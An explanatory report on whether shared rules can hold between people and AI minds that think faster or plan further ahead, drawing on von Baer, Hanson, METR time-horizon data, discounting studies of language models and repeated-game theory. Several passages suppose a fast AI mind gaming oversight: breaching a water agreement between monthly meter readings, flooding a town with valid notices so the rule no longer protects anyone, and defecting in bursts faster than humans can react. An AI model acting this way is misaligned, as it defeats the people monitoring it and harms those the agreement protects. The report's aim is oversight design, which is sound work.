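# Shared norms between minds that live at different speeds and plan over different horizons

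## What it means for minds to live at different speeds

Minds can differ in how fast they think and in how much they care about the distant future. Humans think at roughly the same speed, so a month gives everyone who signs a contract about the same amount of time to think, and none of them will be alive in 120 years. Much of law and ordinary morality relies on these similarities, including notice periods, terms of office, and the expectation that someone who cheats today will have to face the neighbours next week. A mind running on computer hardware might think a thousand times faster or slower than a brain, and at any speed it might care about the year 3000 almost as much as tomorrow. Economics and political theory are as relevant as computer science to whether human values and rules of cooperation could hold between such minds and ordinary people.

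It has also become a practical question. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He wrote that because AI systems can run hundreds of times faster than humans, this country would take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Ten is far less than hundreds, so even in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as a warning to the world, raw speed does not translate directly into advantage.

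### Where the question came from

In an October 1860 lecture to the Russian Entomological Society, Karl Ernst von Baer, one of the founders of embryology, considered how nature would look to people who lived and perceived faster. He argued that people measure nature by the rate at which they take in sense impressions, perhaps six to ten a second. He imagined an 80-year life shortened a thousandfold, to 29 days, with pulse and perception a thousand times faster, so that the person's inner life was just as full. Such a person could follow a musket ball in flight. Born at new moon, they would watch the moon grow and shrink and conclude in old age that it had gone for good. They would know of winter only from old writings, and might doubt them much as von Baer's contemporaries doubted reports of ice ages. If life were a thousand times shorter again, about 40 minutes, grass and flowers would seem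 never to change. A philosopher born at six on a summer evening would warn the grandchildren that the sun was about to disappear forever.

Slowing life down a thousandfold gives the opposite picture. The person lives 80,000 years, and a year feels like eight and three-quarter hours. In about four of those hours, the snow melts and the trees come into leaf, bear fruit and go bare again. The sun crosses the sky in a minute. William James later used the thought experiment in psychology but made an arithmetic mistake. He wrote that winters and summers would pass like quarters of an hour, but at a factor of a thousand, a three-month season would feel like a little over two hours.

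High-speed cameras have since made half of this visible. Richard Fisher, whose book *The Long View* (2023) is the starting point for *The Psychology of Connecting to Deep Time*, observes that anyone with a smartphone can now see roughly what the 40-minute person would see, while the view of the very slow person remains almost entirely out of reach. (Time-lapse film goes some of the way, at least for plants and clouds.)

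Von Baer altered one creature at a time, but the economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagined a whole society of minds running at different speeds. Hanson's "ems" are brain emulations, computer models made from detailed scans of particular human brains, and they think and feel much as the originals did. Running an em twice as fast costs about twice as much, over a range from perhaps a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, so ems choose speeds to suit their work and their budgets. The typical worker is a "kilo-em", running at a thousand times human speed, and a robot body that felt natural to it would stand a millimetre or two tall. Managers run faster, and the retired run very slowly because it is cheap. Speeds clump into classes with their own status and customs, and one vote per em works badly. The whole era might last a year or two, which a kilo-em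 would experience as one or two thousand years. Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive before other kinds of AI could do most human jobs. AI of a quite different design has come first, but the economics of renting speed does not depend on how the mind was made.

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how the world would seem to a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, in a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*. A friend's dropped teacup would drift towards the carpet for several hours, long enough to order a replacement and take a nap. This overestimates the time, since a one-metre fall takes just under half a second, which would seem like about 75 minutes at that speed and seven and a half minutes at a thousand times human speed.

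Andrew Critch, who works on the risks of AI, used the same picture to persuade people. Critch found that people asked for a single story of how AI might go wrong, thought of a way to prevent that particular story, and stopped worrying. So Critch began showing them a slow-motion film of people who hardly seem to move, and asked them to imagine a year in which machines all over the world make decisions ten million times faster than humans do. About fifteen people saw the film and about fifteen heard the argument without it. Critch judged, without measuring it, that the viewers spent considerably longer working out for themselves what could go wrong. The film shows a much smaller difference in speed than the argument describes. Going by its frame rates, it slows life by a factor of about 26. The figure of ten million comes from dividing the clock rate of a microprocessor by the firing rate of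 a neuron. It is a poor guide to how fast a whole mind could think, let alone act, because heat, distance and slow machinery all limit speed.

### Speed, horizon, patience and lifespan

Von Baer changed both the speed of perception and the lifespan. The 29-day person perceives quickly, but never sees a winter because they die after 29 days. With the same quick perception and 80 calendar years to live, they would see eighty winters, each seeming to come a thousand years after the last. Discussions of fast or far-sighted minds often conflate speed of thought, planning horizon, patience and lifespan, which need separating because they can vary independently.

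Calendar time is the time shown by clocks, which is the same for everyone. Subjective time is time as measured by a mind's own thinking. A mind's speed ratio is the number of subjective years it lives through in one calendar year, with a human at 1. Speed has to be expressed as a ratio because nothing would change if everything sped up equally, as *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) points out. Speeding up means that more events of one kind happen relative to others, or that events happen in a different order. The change of order is more serious for shared rules. For example, a theft that used to take longer than a call to the police may now be over before anyone can make the call.

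Speed also differs from cleverness and from the number of minds at work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at the same time find it only a little sooner than one would.

A mind's planning horizon is how far ahead it plans in calendar time. A forester who plants oaks thinks at ordinary human speed but plans a century or more ahead. A program that trades shares in microseconds may have no plans beyond the close of the market.

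Patience is how much weight a mind gives to later results. Economists express it as a discount rate, the yearly rate at which that weight falls as results move further into the future. A patient mind has a low rate. A mind may discount later results because it might not live to see them, because it expects to be richer by then, or because it simply prefers things soon. A mind can have foresight or patience without the other. An engineer can model a nuclear waste store for ten thousand years, and the ministry that reads the model can still use a discount rate that gives almost no weight to the last nine thousand. Another mind might care deeply about the year 3000 but have no idea how to affect it.

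A lifespan can be long in subjective time and short in calendar time, or the reverse. Hanson expects emulated minds to grow inflexible with experience and to lose out to younger ones within a few subjective centuries. A kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, would live through three centuries and be ready to retire in about 110 calendar days. Lifespan also doesn't determine how patient a mind is. People write wills and plant trees for great-grandchildren they will never meet, and an immortal being could still want quick results.

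### Two standard cases

This report uses two imaginary minds as reference points. The *fast mind* has a speed ratio of 1,000, the same as Hanson's typical em. The *long-range planner* has a discount rate of 0.01% per calendar year, whatever its speed. The fast mind can have any discount rate, so one mind could be both.

The planner's weights follow from the standard formula for constant discounting. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a result *t* calendar years away has the weight e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718. A result today has weight 1. The planner discounts at 0.01% a year, so for a result a thousand years away, *rt* is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 and the weight is about 0.90. For a person who discounts at 2% a year, *rt* is 20 and the weight is about two billionths.

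| Calendar time | How long it lasts for the fast mind | Weight the long-range planner gives a result that far off | Weight a person discounting at 2% gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 weeks | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 4 years (one elected term) | 4,000 years | 99.96% | 92% |
| 100 years | 100,000 years | 99% | 14% |
| 1,000 years | 1 million years | 90% | about 2 billionths |

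The weight the person gives the future halves about every 35 years, while the planner's halves about every 6,900. Over a single term of office the two weights hardly differ. After a century the planner's is seven times the person's, and after a millennium the person's is almost zero.

Contrary to a common intuition, speed alone makes a thousand-year strategy harder for a mind to contemplate. As the second column shows, a mind that experiences a thousand years for every calendar year would have to live through a million years of its own to reach the end of the strategy.

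If the fast mind also had human impatience and discounted at 2% per *subjective* year, it would give a result one calendar month away about a fifth of the weight of a result today. It would give a result one calendar year away two billionths of that weight, the same as the person in the table gives to a result 1,000 years away. Such a mind would be more short-sighted than any planner people had dealt with. To match the long-range planner, a fast mind would need a rate per subjective year a thousand times lower than that planner's rate per calendar year, or 0.00001%. Which clock an artificial mind would discount by depends on how it was made and can't be inferred from its speed alone.

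A thousand-year plan could feel immediate only to a mind that was slow or paused. At a thousandth of human speed, the plan still takes a subjective year. Much slower minds are conceivable, and *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) describes how Hanson estimated the lower limit. Running an emulation more slowly reduces computing costs, but storing its memories costs the same at any speed, so slowing it further saves little once storage is the main expense. Hanson used the relative prices of computing and storage to estimate that the slowest emulations would run at between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. A thousand years would pass in about three subjective seconds at the middle estimate and in nearly nine hours at a millionth of human speed.

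A paused mind experiences no time during the pause. Present-day AI agents are a little closer to this than people are, because even those that operate a computer screen see it as a series of separate screenshots, as *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) notes.

The distant result is immediate to a very patient mind in another sense. If the long-range planner runs at human speed, the thousand years feel as long to it as they would to a person. But it values an outcome at the end of them at nine-tenths of what the same outcome would be worth today, so that outcome affects what it does now.

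### What it takes for a norm to survive

A norm is a rule of conduct that the members of a group expect each other to keep. They respond when someone breaks it, perhaps with a fine or a cold look. Cooperation means that each side holds back from taking something it could take, because both end up better off than if neither had held back. Values are the standards by which a mind judges one outcome better than another. People can share norms without sharing values, as neighbours of different religions do when they agree on quiet hours.

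A difference in speed does not by itself involve a disagreement about values. An emulation of a kind person, sped up a thousandfold, starts out kind. But it has a thousand years of experience in each calendar year, and Hanson expects emulations running at different speeds to develop different cultures. The planner's discount rate, by contrast, is already close to being a value. The planner and a person who discounts the future at 2% could want the same things for the same town and still disagree about whether to spend the money on people alive now or on people alive in the year 3000.

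Norms across a gap in speed have some precedent. *Superintelligence 5* describes how a shop employee can stop a thief at once, while the chain that employs them may take months or years to think anything through. The chain copes by working out procedures and incentives in advance. That gap is modest, and there are humans on both sides. Evidence about artificial minds is thin. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a review of research on how AI agents behave, found it still unclear whether agents that spend a long time among humans come to share norms with them, adapt to their values or drift away.

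A norm survives, as the term is used here, when four conditions hold at once: both sides have reason to keep it, each can tell when it is broken, both can take part in revising it, and it still protects what it was made to protect. Fairness is not one of them, and a norm can survive for a long time on terms that heavily favour one side.

Suppose a town and an artificial mind draw water from the same reservoir, and neither may change how much it takes without thirty days' notice. For the fast mind, thirty days is 82 years. It has reason to wait that long only if it values the town's goodwill, or its own convictions, more than 82 years of extra water. The long-range planner hardly notices the delay. Its reasons for following the rule depend more on what it expects of the reservoir and the town in several centuries.

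Detecting a broken rule depends on how often anyone checks. If the town reads the meter once a month, the fast mind can draw too much for an hour, which is six weeks by its own count, and cut back long before the next reading. Sandberg calls the difference between the speed of a process and the speed of those who are supposed to control it a "cybernetic gap". The planner's violations may be hard to detect because the harm takes so long to appear. It could make a change to the dam that does no visible harm for two hundred years, by which time nobody remembers what the agreement said about dams.

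A council that takes three months to amend the rule gives the fast mind nearly 250 years to prepare its case. The councillors would still vote, but they might be choosing among options that the fast mind had drafted, tested and rebutted many times. The fast mind could complain that its circumstances had changed completely while it waited for the meeting. The people who made the agreement with the planner will die, and over a thousand years some forty generations of townspeople would need a real chance to change it.

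The last condition concerns the norm's purpose rather than its wording. The town wanted thirty days' notice so that people could object before the water was gone. If the fast mind files a thousand correct notices a day, it follows the rule as written, but nobody in the town can read them all, so the rule no longer protects them. A norm can also lose its purpose without anyone exploiting its wording. Three centuries later, the town might drink desalinated seawater while a scrupulous planner still sends notices to an empty office, and the norm would have lapsed even though neither side ever broke it.

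## Measuring the gap in speed and foresight

Whether thirty days' notice is reasonable depends on how fast the other party thinks, how far ahead it can plan and how steeply it discounts the future. Nobody has built the fast mind or the long-range planner, but researchers have measured similar quantities in people and in language models, the text-generating systems that run most of today's AI agents.

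### Speed

A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. For the fast mind, that is about four minutes. But a machine can act before people can with much less than a thousandfold speed advantage. The control unit of a car's airbag determines whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, and Sandberg points out that electronics could already do this in the early 1970s.

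Reaction time measures how soon a person begins to respond, but not how much they can do after that. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people act at about 10 bits per second, where a bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A very good typist, for example, hits about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. Other skilled activities have similar rates, even though the senses take in something like a billion bits a second. The estimate covers only behaviour, and a good deal of thinking may never show up in what people do.

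Language models produce tokens, which are words or pieces of words, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. In 2025, commercial services typically ran large models at about 50 to a few hundred tokens a second, and some specialised chips passed a thousand. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes 4,500 words a minute, about thirty times as fast as people talk. If each letter carries one bit of information, the model's rate is nearly forty times Zheng and Meister's figure for humans.

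Neither figure is a speed ratio, because nobody knows how many tokens make up a second of thought. A brain emulation's speed can be compared with that of the brain it copies, but a language model has no such reference point. It may write ten thousand tokens of reasoning before answering one question and answer another with a single token, and the network does far more calculation for each token than the token shows. Faster hardware would raise the model's speed ratio in proportion, but the original ratio would still be unknown.

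A model that generates tokens quickly can still be slow to answer. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-reasoner questions that needed only a number from 1 to 8 in reply. The model took over 48 hours to answer fewer than 500 requests, or about six minutes each. Some of that time may have been queueing at the provider, but a person could have answered each question in under a minute.

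Timing whole jobs avoids the conversion problem. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the nonprofit METR updates as it tests new systems, reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete. The agents write code faster, take fewer steps and look fewer things up. METR gives no exact times because they vary so much with the provider and the set-up, and the comparison excludes tasks the agents failed. Still, "several times" is much closer to Amodei's factor of ten than to the fast mind's factor of a thousand.

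### Length of work

METR is better known for its time horizons. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the agent is estimated to have a 50% chance of success. METR pays experienced professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

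Horizons have grown steeply. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval on the last figure ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Human data are also sparse for long tasks, since METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

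In November 2026, METR staff published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than any in the old set, and others with no clear answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did less well where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

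The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 hours or 28. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the human time rises from 2 minutes to 30, but get steadily more difficult beyond that. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

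The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. METR would accept at least part of this, since it describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work and found that agents did worse on messier ones.

A time horizon is the time a person would need for the task. Even if measured perfectly, it would not give the agent's running time or its planning horizon, which is how far ahead the agent is planning. Planting an oak takes ten minutes but may be part of a 150-year plan, while an agent can do 12 hours' worth of programming on software that will be used for only a few days.

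The two are still related. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task, in its sense, is more like debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault, and a mind with plans for the next millennium would certainly need to sustain such a chain of work. But training may not extend this skill to plans on that scale, whose success would take extremely long to confirm. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and Newsroom America notes that this is harder to apply when confirmation is slow.

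### Patience

Psychologists measure patience by offering people a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard set of 27 such questions. The answers yield a discount parameter, *k*. A sum *A* that arrives after *D* days is worth *A*/(1 + *kD*) today, so it loses half its value after 1/*k* days. This hyperbolic curve falls quickly at first and then flattens out, unlike the constant discounting of the two standard cases.

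For people without a drug problem, the discount rate *k* is about 0.013, so a 77-day wait halves the value they place on a promised sum. All the models had rates below 0.005. Claude and Gemini both scored 0.0016, so halving the value would take a 625-day wait. They looked about eight times as patient as people, but still far less patient than the long-range planner.

| | Weight of a result one year away | Weight of a result 1,000 years away |
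|---|---|---|
| People answering the questions (*k* = 0.013) | 17% | 0.02% |
| Claude and Gemini (*k* = 0.0016) | 63% | 0.2% |
| Person discounting at 2% a year | 98% | about 2 billionths |
| Long-range planner | 99.99% | 90% |

The first two figures in the last column are unreliable because the questionnaire's longest delay is about six months, and everything beyond that is extrapolated from the formula's flat tail. The extrapolation implies that an impatient respondent cares far more about the year 3000 than someone who discounts at a steady 2%.

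The models were also no longer patient when the method changed. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, varying the later sum until the model switched its choice. The average *k* was 0.076 for one and 0.084 for the other, several times the human figure. On many questions the larger model never switched. When asked to reason in writing first, Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $85 in a week, citing inflation, and still chose the $31 when the later offer reached $620. When told to answer as a heroin patient, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for the same sum it could have had immediately.

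Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found no orderly discounting in most of the open models they tested, so a single discount rate would describe very little about those models. Anyone who discounts should want a bigger premium for a longer wait, but Qwen3-4B would accept a smaller one. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which often failed to switch in the other study.

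Instructions don't reliably change models' time preferences either. Mazyaki and colleagues told 12 models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, then asked at what point they would switch from taking a few cents now to waiting some weeks for slightly more. Only the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, shifted roughly as far as the test allowed. GPT-4o shifted in the wrong direction, and some others gave the same answer whatever the instruction.

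Larger models did better on a test of whether choices fit a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave each of 30 models 960 investment questions that offered either $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. When the question set a deadline of one, two or five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose it almost every time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model at the centre of the study, chose the larger sum about half the time, and mostly took whichever option was listed first.

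Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect the Claude models of using a crude rule, "under ten years, take the early money", but correct reasoning would also produce a sharp switch at ten years, because that is when the larger sum arrives. The better evidence is that the smaller Claude models began to be swayed by the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away. With no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later sum 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% of the time when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it more than 90% of the time in either order.

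Even that steady preference reveals little about the very long term. A mind would prefer $20,000 in six months to $100,000 in ten years only if it discounted at more than about 17% a year. The person at 2% and the long-range planner would both take the later money, so this choice doesn't distinguish them. A choice between $100 today and $101 in a year would, because the person would take the $100 and the planner would wait.

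Hypothetical money poses a more basic problem. The model never receives it, has nothing to spend it on and does not live through the delay, so its answer may reflect what people have written about saving more than anything that guides its own work. An agent at work shows patience in other ways, such as fixing a fault properly when a quick patch would pass today's test, or leaving water in a reservoir that it will need again. The questions also state every delay in calendar days, so they can't show whether an agent discounts by the calendar, by its own steps or by the end of the session. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave the study of agents to future work. A more direct test might have an agent run a simulated reservoir for a hundred rounds, with each round lasting a minute in one version and a month in another.

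Any result would apply only to one version of a model in one setting. Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted the small model's preference between short-term and long-term answers by adding a set of numbers to its internal activity partway through a calculation. At the strongest setting that worked well, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. An operator could in principle make a patient agent impatient after it had signed an agreement.

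### Why usable speed is lower than thinking speed

A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person can't do everything a thousand times faster. Sandberg begins with signal delay. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and optical fibre carries signals at about 70% of the speed of light. A message from London to New York and back therefore takes at least 53 milliseconds, or 53 seconds for the fast mind, so a conversation would be slow but possible. For a mind running at ten million times human speed, which Critch asked people to imagine, the same round trip would take six days. A very fast mind would also have to be physically small, or its parts would spend most of their time waiting for signals from each other.

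Fast sensing is noisy. A shorter look takes in less light or sound, and random variation makes up a larger share of it. Suppose a camera collects a million photons in the time a person takes to glance at something, with a random error of about 0.1%. The fast mind's glance is a thousand times shorter, so it collects a thousand photons, with an error of about 3%. The fast mind can reduce the error by looking for longer, but then it gives up some of its speed.

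Machinery adds a longer wait. In Sandberg's model, the delay between a command and the response is (2/*v* + *K*)*L* seconds, where *L* is the size of the machine, *v* is the speed of the signal and *K* is the machine's sluggishness. Larger machines respond more slowly, which is one reason tiny bodies would suit Hanson's kilo-ems. If a full-sized robot hand took half a second to close, a kilo-em would experience the wait as more than eight minutes.

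Some work has to happen in order. A million processors can add a million numbers in about twenty rounds by adding them in pairs and then adding the results. They can't split up the paths of three bodies that pull on each other in space the same way, because each position depends on the one before. Sandberg connects this to Amdahl's law, which describes how much extra processors can speed up a task. The same arithmetic applies to a fast mind in slow surroundings. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a job's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

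| Share of the job that is thinking | Whole job, thinking 1,000 times faster | Whole job, thinking 10 million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 90% | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 91 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 10 million times |

When a tenth of a job runs at the world's pace, speeding up a mind from a thousand to ten million times human speed barely shortens the job. Slow evidence can also limit a fast mind. At a thousand times human speed, it would have a thousand subjective years to study each year's rainfall, but still only one year of new data.

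Critics of Critch's argument objected that thinking millions of times faster does not let a machine act millions of times faster. A drone still has to fly to its target. The energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so flying a hundred times faster would take at least ten thousand times the energy, and existing drones would break up long before reaching that speed. Anything that needs a person's agreement also has to wait for the person to read and reply.

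The objection is a good one for drones and factories, but it is much weaker for dealings that are entirely digital. Two programs can agree on a price, sign a contract and break it without moving any goods or machinery. A fast mind can also talk with thousands of people at once, each of whom notices only prompt replies, and it can hire some of them to do physical work. At the reservoir, a valve takes as long to open for the fast mind as for anyone else, and the width of the pipe limits how much water it can draw in an hour. But if the town sells water rights on an electronic market, the same mind could trade next year's supply thousands of times in that hour.

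## Checking whether both sides gain by keeping their word

Suppose the town and the fast mind agree to limit how much water each takes from the reservoir and sells. The agreement will last only if each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. That depends on how much a side would gain by cheating, how soon the other would react, and how much the cheater cares about what happens afterwards.

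### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Economists study this problem with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Each side either keeps the norm or breaks it. The payoffs below are in units of benefit per calendar year.

| | Mind keeps the norm | Mind breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Town keeps the norm** | 3 each | town 0, mind 5 |
| **Town breaks it** | town 5, mind 0 | 1 each |

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the same four numbers in *Discounted Repeated Games*. By convention, *T* is the payoff for a one-sided breach (5), *R* the payoff when both keep the norm (3) and *P* the payoff when both break it (1). If the two sides met only once, each would do better by breaking the norm whatever the other did, since it would get 5 rather than 3 if the other kept the norm and 1 rather than 0 if the other broke it. Both would then get 1 when they could have had 3.

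Repetition can change this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in 1950. When the same two sides keep meeting, each can threaten to stop cooperating. The simplest such threat, called the grim trigger, is to keep the norm as long as the other side does and to break it forever once the other side breaks it.

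The threat takes time to work. The response lag, *L*, is the calendar time between a breach and the other side's effective reaction. Standard repeated-game theory gives the longest lag at which the threat still works. At a discount rate *r*, a benefit of 1 a year forever is worth 1/*r* today, so keeping the norm is worth *R*/*r*. A mind that breaks the norm gets *T* a year until the other side reacts and *P* a year from then on. That is worth (*T*(1 − e^(−*rL*)) + *P*e^(−*rL*))/*r*. Keeping the norm is at least as good when

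*rL* ≤ ln((*T* − *P*)/(*T* − *R*)) = ln(4/2) ≈ 0.69.

With these payoffs, a mind that breaks its word gains 2 a year during the lag and loses 2 a year ever after. The gains and losses balance when a payoff at the end of the lag counts half as much as one today. The longest tolerable lag is therefore the time it takes for a mind's discounting to halve the value of a payoff, which is about 35 years for a person who discounts at 2% and about 6,900 years for the long-range planner.

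The limit on *rL* depends on the stakes. If a one-sided breach brought in 11 a year, the limit would fall from 0.69 to 0.22. Harsher punishment at the original stakes would raise the limit only to 0.92, even if the punished side got nothing.

The grim trigger also assumes that the town never forgives. If the town eventually forgives, the punishment has to last somewhat longer than the breach went unanswered. For a person with a 2% discount rate who cheats for a year before the town responds, just over a year of punishment is enough.

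The condition has to hold for each side separately, using that side's own discount rate and the *other* side's lag. The fast mind would notice and answer a breach by the town almost at once, so the town has practically nothing to gain from one. The agreement could still fail, because the town would be slow to notice and answer a breach by the fast mind.

*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) tested the effect of the lag on people. Pairs of students played prisoner's dilemmas that lasted 60 seconds and earned money throughout. Some pairs could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, others could switch only eight times, at fixed intervals, and others chose once for the whole minute. The median rate of mutual cooperation was 89% in continuous play, 25% with eight intervals and zero with a single choice. When the number of intervals varied from 2 to 60, cooperation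 rose almost in proportion as the intervals got shorter, and with one-second intervals it came close to the continuous rate.

In continuous play, most pairs cooperated until the last few seconds, even though the students knew exactly when each game would end. Standard theory predicts that a known end should destroy cooperation. Neither side can be punished for defecting in the last moment, so both defect then, which removes the reason to cooperate in the moment before, and so on back to the start. Friedman and Oprea explain the result by how little a player loses by defecting second. The median player took 0.62 seconds to answer a defection, so a player who waited too long lost only about 1% of the game.

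Some players still found a way to profit from defecting. One switched to defection for an instant, switched back before the partner could react, and repeated this until the partner retaliated. Each switch earned a fraction of a penny. Players with the same reflexes had little to gain from this, and few did it consistently, but the fast mind could do it thousands of times before a human could react once. The experiment supports the general claim that quick reactions help, but it doesn't show what happens when only one side is quick, because nobody played against a partner with a much shorter lag.

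A short lag can also protect agreements that other people would rather see fail. Friedman and Oprea mention a computerised system from the early 1990s that let US airlines change prices quickly and watch their rivals' prices. The US Department of Justice held that the system helped them keep fares high, costing passengers up to $2 billion.

### What makes up a discount rate

The tolerable lag depends heavily on *r*, so it matters why a mind discounts later rewards. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares explanations from biology, psychology, economics and machine learning, and finds three broad origins. A mind may be impatient. It may face a hazard, the risk of never collecting the reward because it dies, something intervenes or the reward spoils. Or the standard by which it values the reward may change, as when inflation erodes a fixed sum. These three components add up to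 a single rate.

Speed affects them differently. A mind with inborn impatience loses interest as its own time passes, so in calendar terms a faster mind loses interest sooner. A flood or a power cut that would end the arrangement is no more likely in a given calendar year because someone is thinking quickly. If the standard of value stays constant, the calendar discount rate is therefore

*r* = *sρ* + *h*,

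where *s* is the speed ratio, *ρ* the inborn impatience per subjective year and *h* the hazard per calendar year. This formula applies the standard additive rule to minds of different speeds, and nobody has yet tested it on such minds. Dividing 0.69 by *r* gives the longest tolerable lag.

| Speed ratio | Longest lag with 2% inborn impatience and no hazard | Longest lag with a 2% calendar hazard and no inborn impatience |
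|---|---|---|
| 1 (human) | 35 years | 35 years |
| 1,000 (fast mind) | 13 days | 35 years |
| 1,000,000 | 18 minutes | 35 years |

If the town reads the reservoir's meter once a month, a fast mind with human-like inborn impatience would gain by breaking the agreement just after a reading. It would not gain if the town read the meter weekly and responded promptly. If the mind's 2% came entirely from risks that build up with calendar time, checking once a decade would be enough.

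It is hard to know which column would apply even to an emulation of a particular person. Tannira and Bettencourt note that the risk of death accounts for only a tenth to a hundredth of the impatience measured in people and animals. Much of the rest may come from circumstances, such as poverty or unpredictable income, that make waiting a poor choice. An emulation without those worries might be far more patient than the person it was copied from. Artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning often have a built-in discount factor, which makes each step count for slightly less than the one before, but designers mostly choose it for convenience. An agent that really valued each step at 99% of the previous one would tolerate a lag of about 69 steps, or just over a minute at one step a second.

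Hazard can matter even to a very patient mind. If the long-range planner faced an additional 10% yearly risk of being replaced, the longest lag it could tolerate would fall from 6,900 years to under seven. A decline in the value of the relationship has the same effect. Tannira and Bettencourt show that slower growth in rewards looks exactly like faster discounting, so a mind that expected everything at stake in the reservoir to shrink by 10% a year would behave as if its yearly discount rate were 10 percentage points higher.

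Speed can also make a breach more profitable, above all in electronic trading. Suppose a one-sided breach gained the fast mind 2,000 a year instead of 2, because it could make a thousand dishonest trades in the time a person made one. The limit on *rL* would then fall from 0.69 to 0.001, and at a 2% calendar discount rate, the tolerable lag would fall from 35 years to 18 days. So a mind with no inborn impatience could still need watching almost as closely as an impatient one.

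In practice, neither side would know the other's discount rate precisely, and measurements of present-day models are too unstable to supply it. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) shows which agreements hold despite this uncertainty. If both sides can see every breach, they only need to know that the other's discount rate is below the threshold. If each side sees only its own noisy signals, independent of the other's, no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma survives uncertainty about the discount rate. Cooperation would then require each side to be exactly indifferent between forgiving and punishing, and even a small error about patience removes that indifference. A town unsure how patient its partner is therefore has a strong reason to make the meter readings public.

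### When one side is much more patient

A patient partner can sometimes make up for an impatient one. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, studied a cartel, a group of sellers who agree to keep prices high. Any member can cheat by charging slightly less and taking the whole market, after which a price war wipes out everyone's profit. Each firm has its own discount factor, the weight it gives to profit one period later. Obara and Zincenko proved that *n* firms can sustain a profitable price if and only if their *average* discount factor exceeds (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is one half for two firms.

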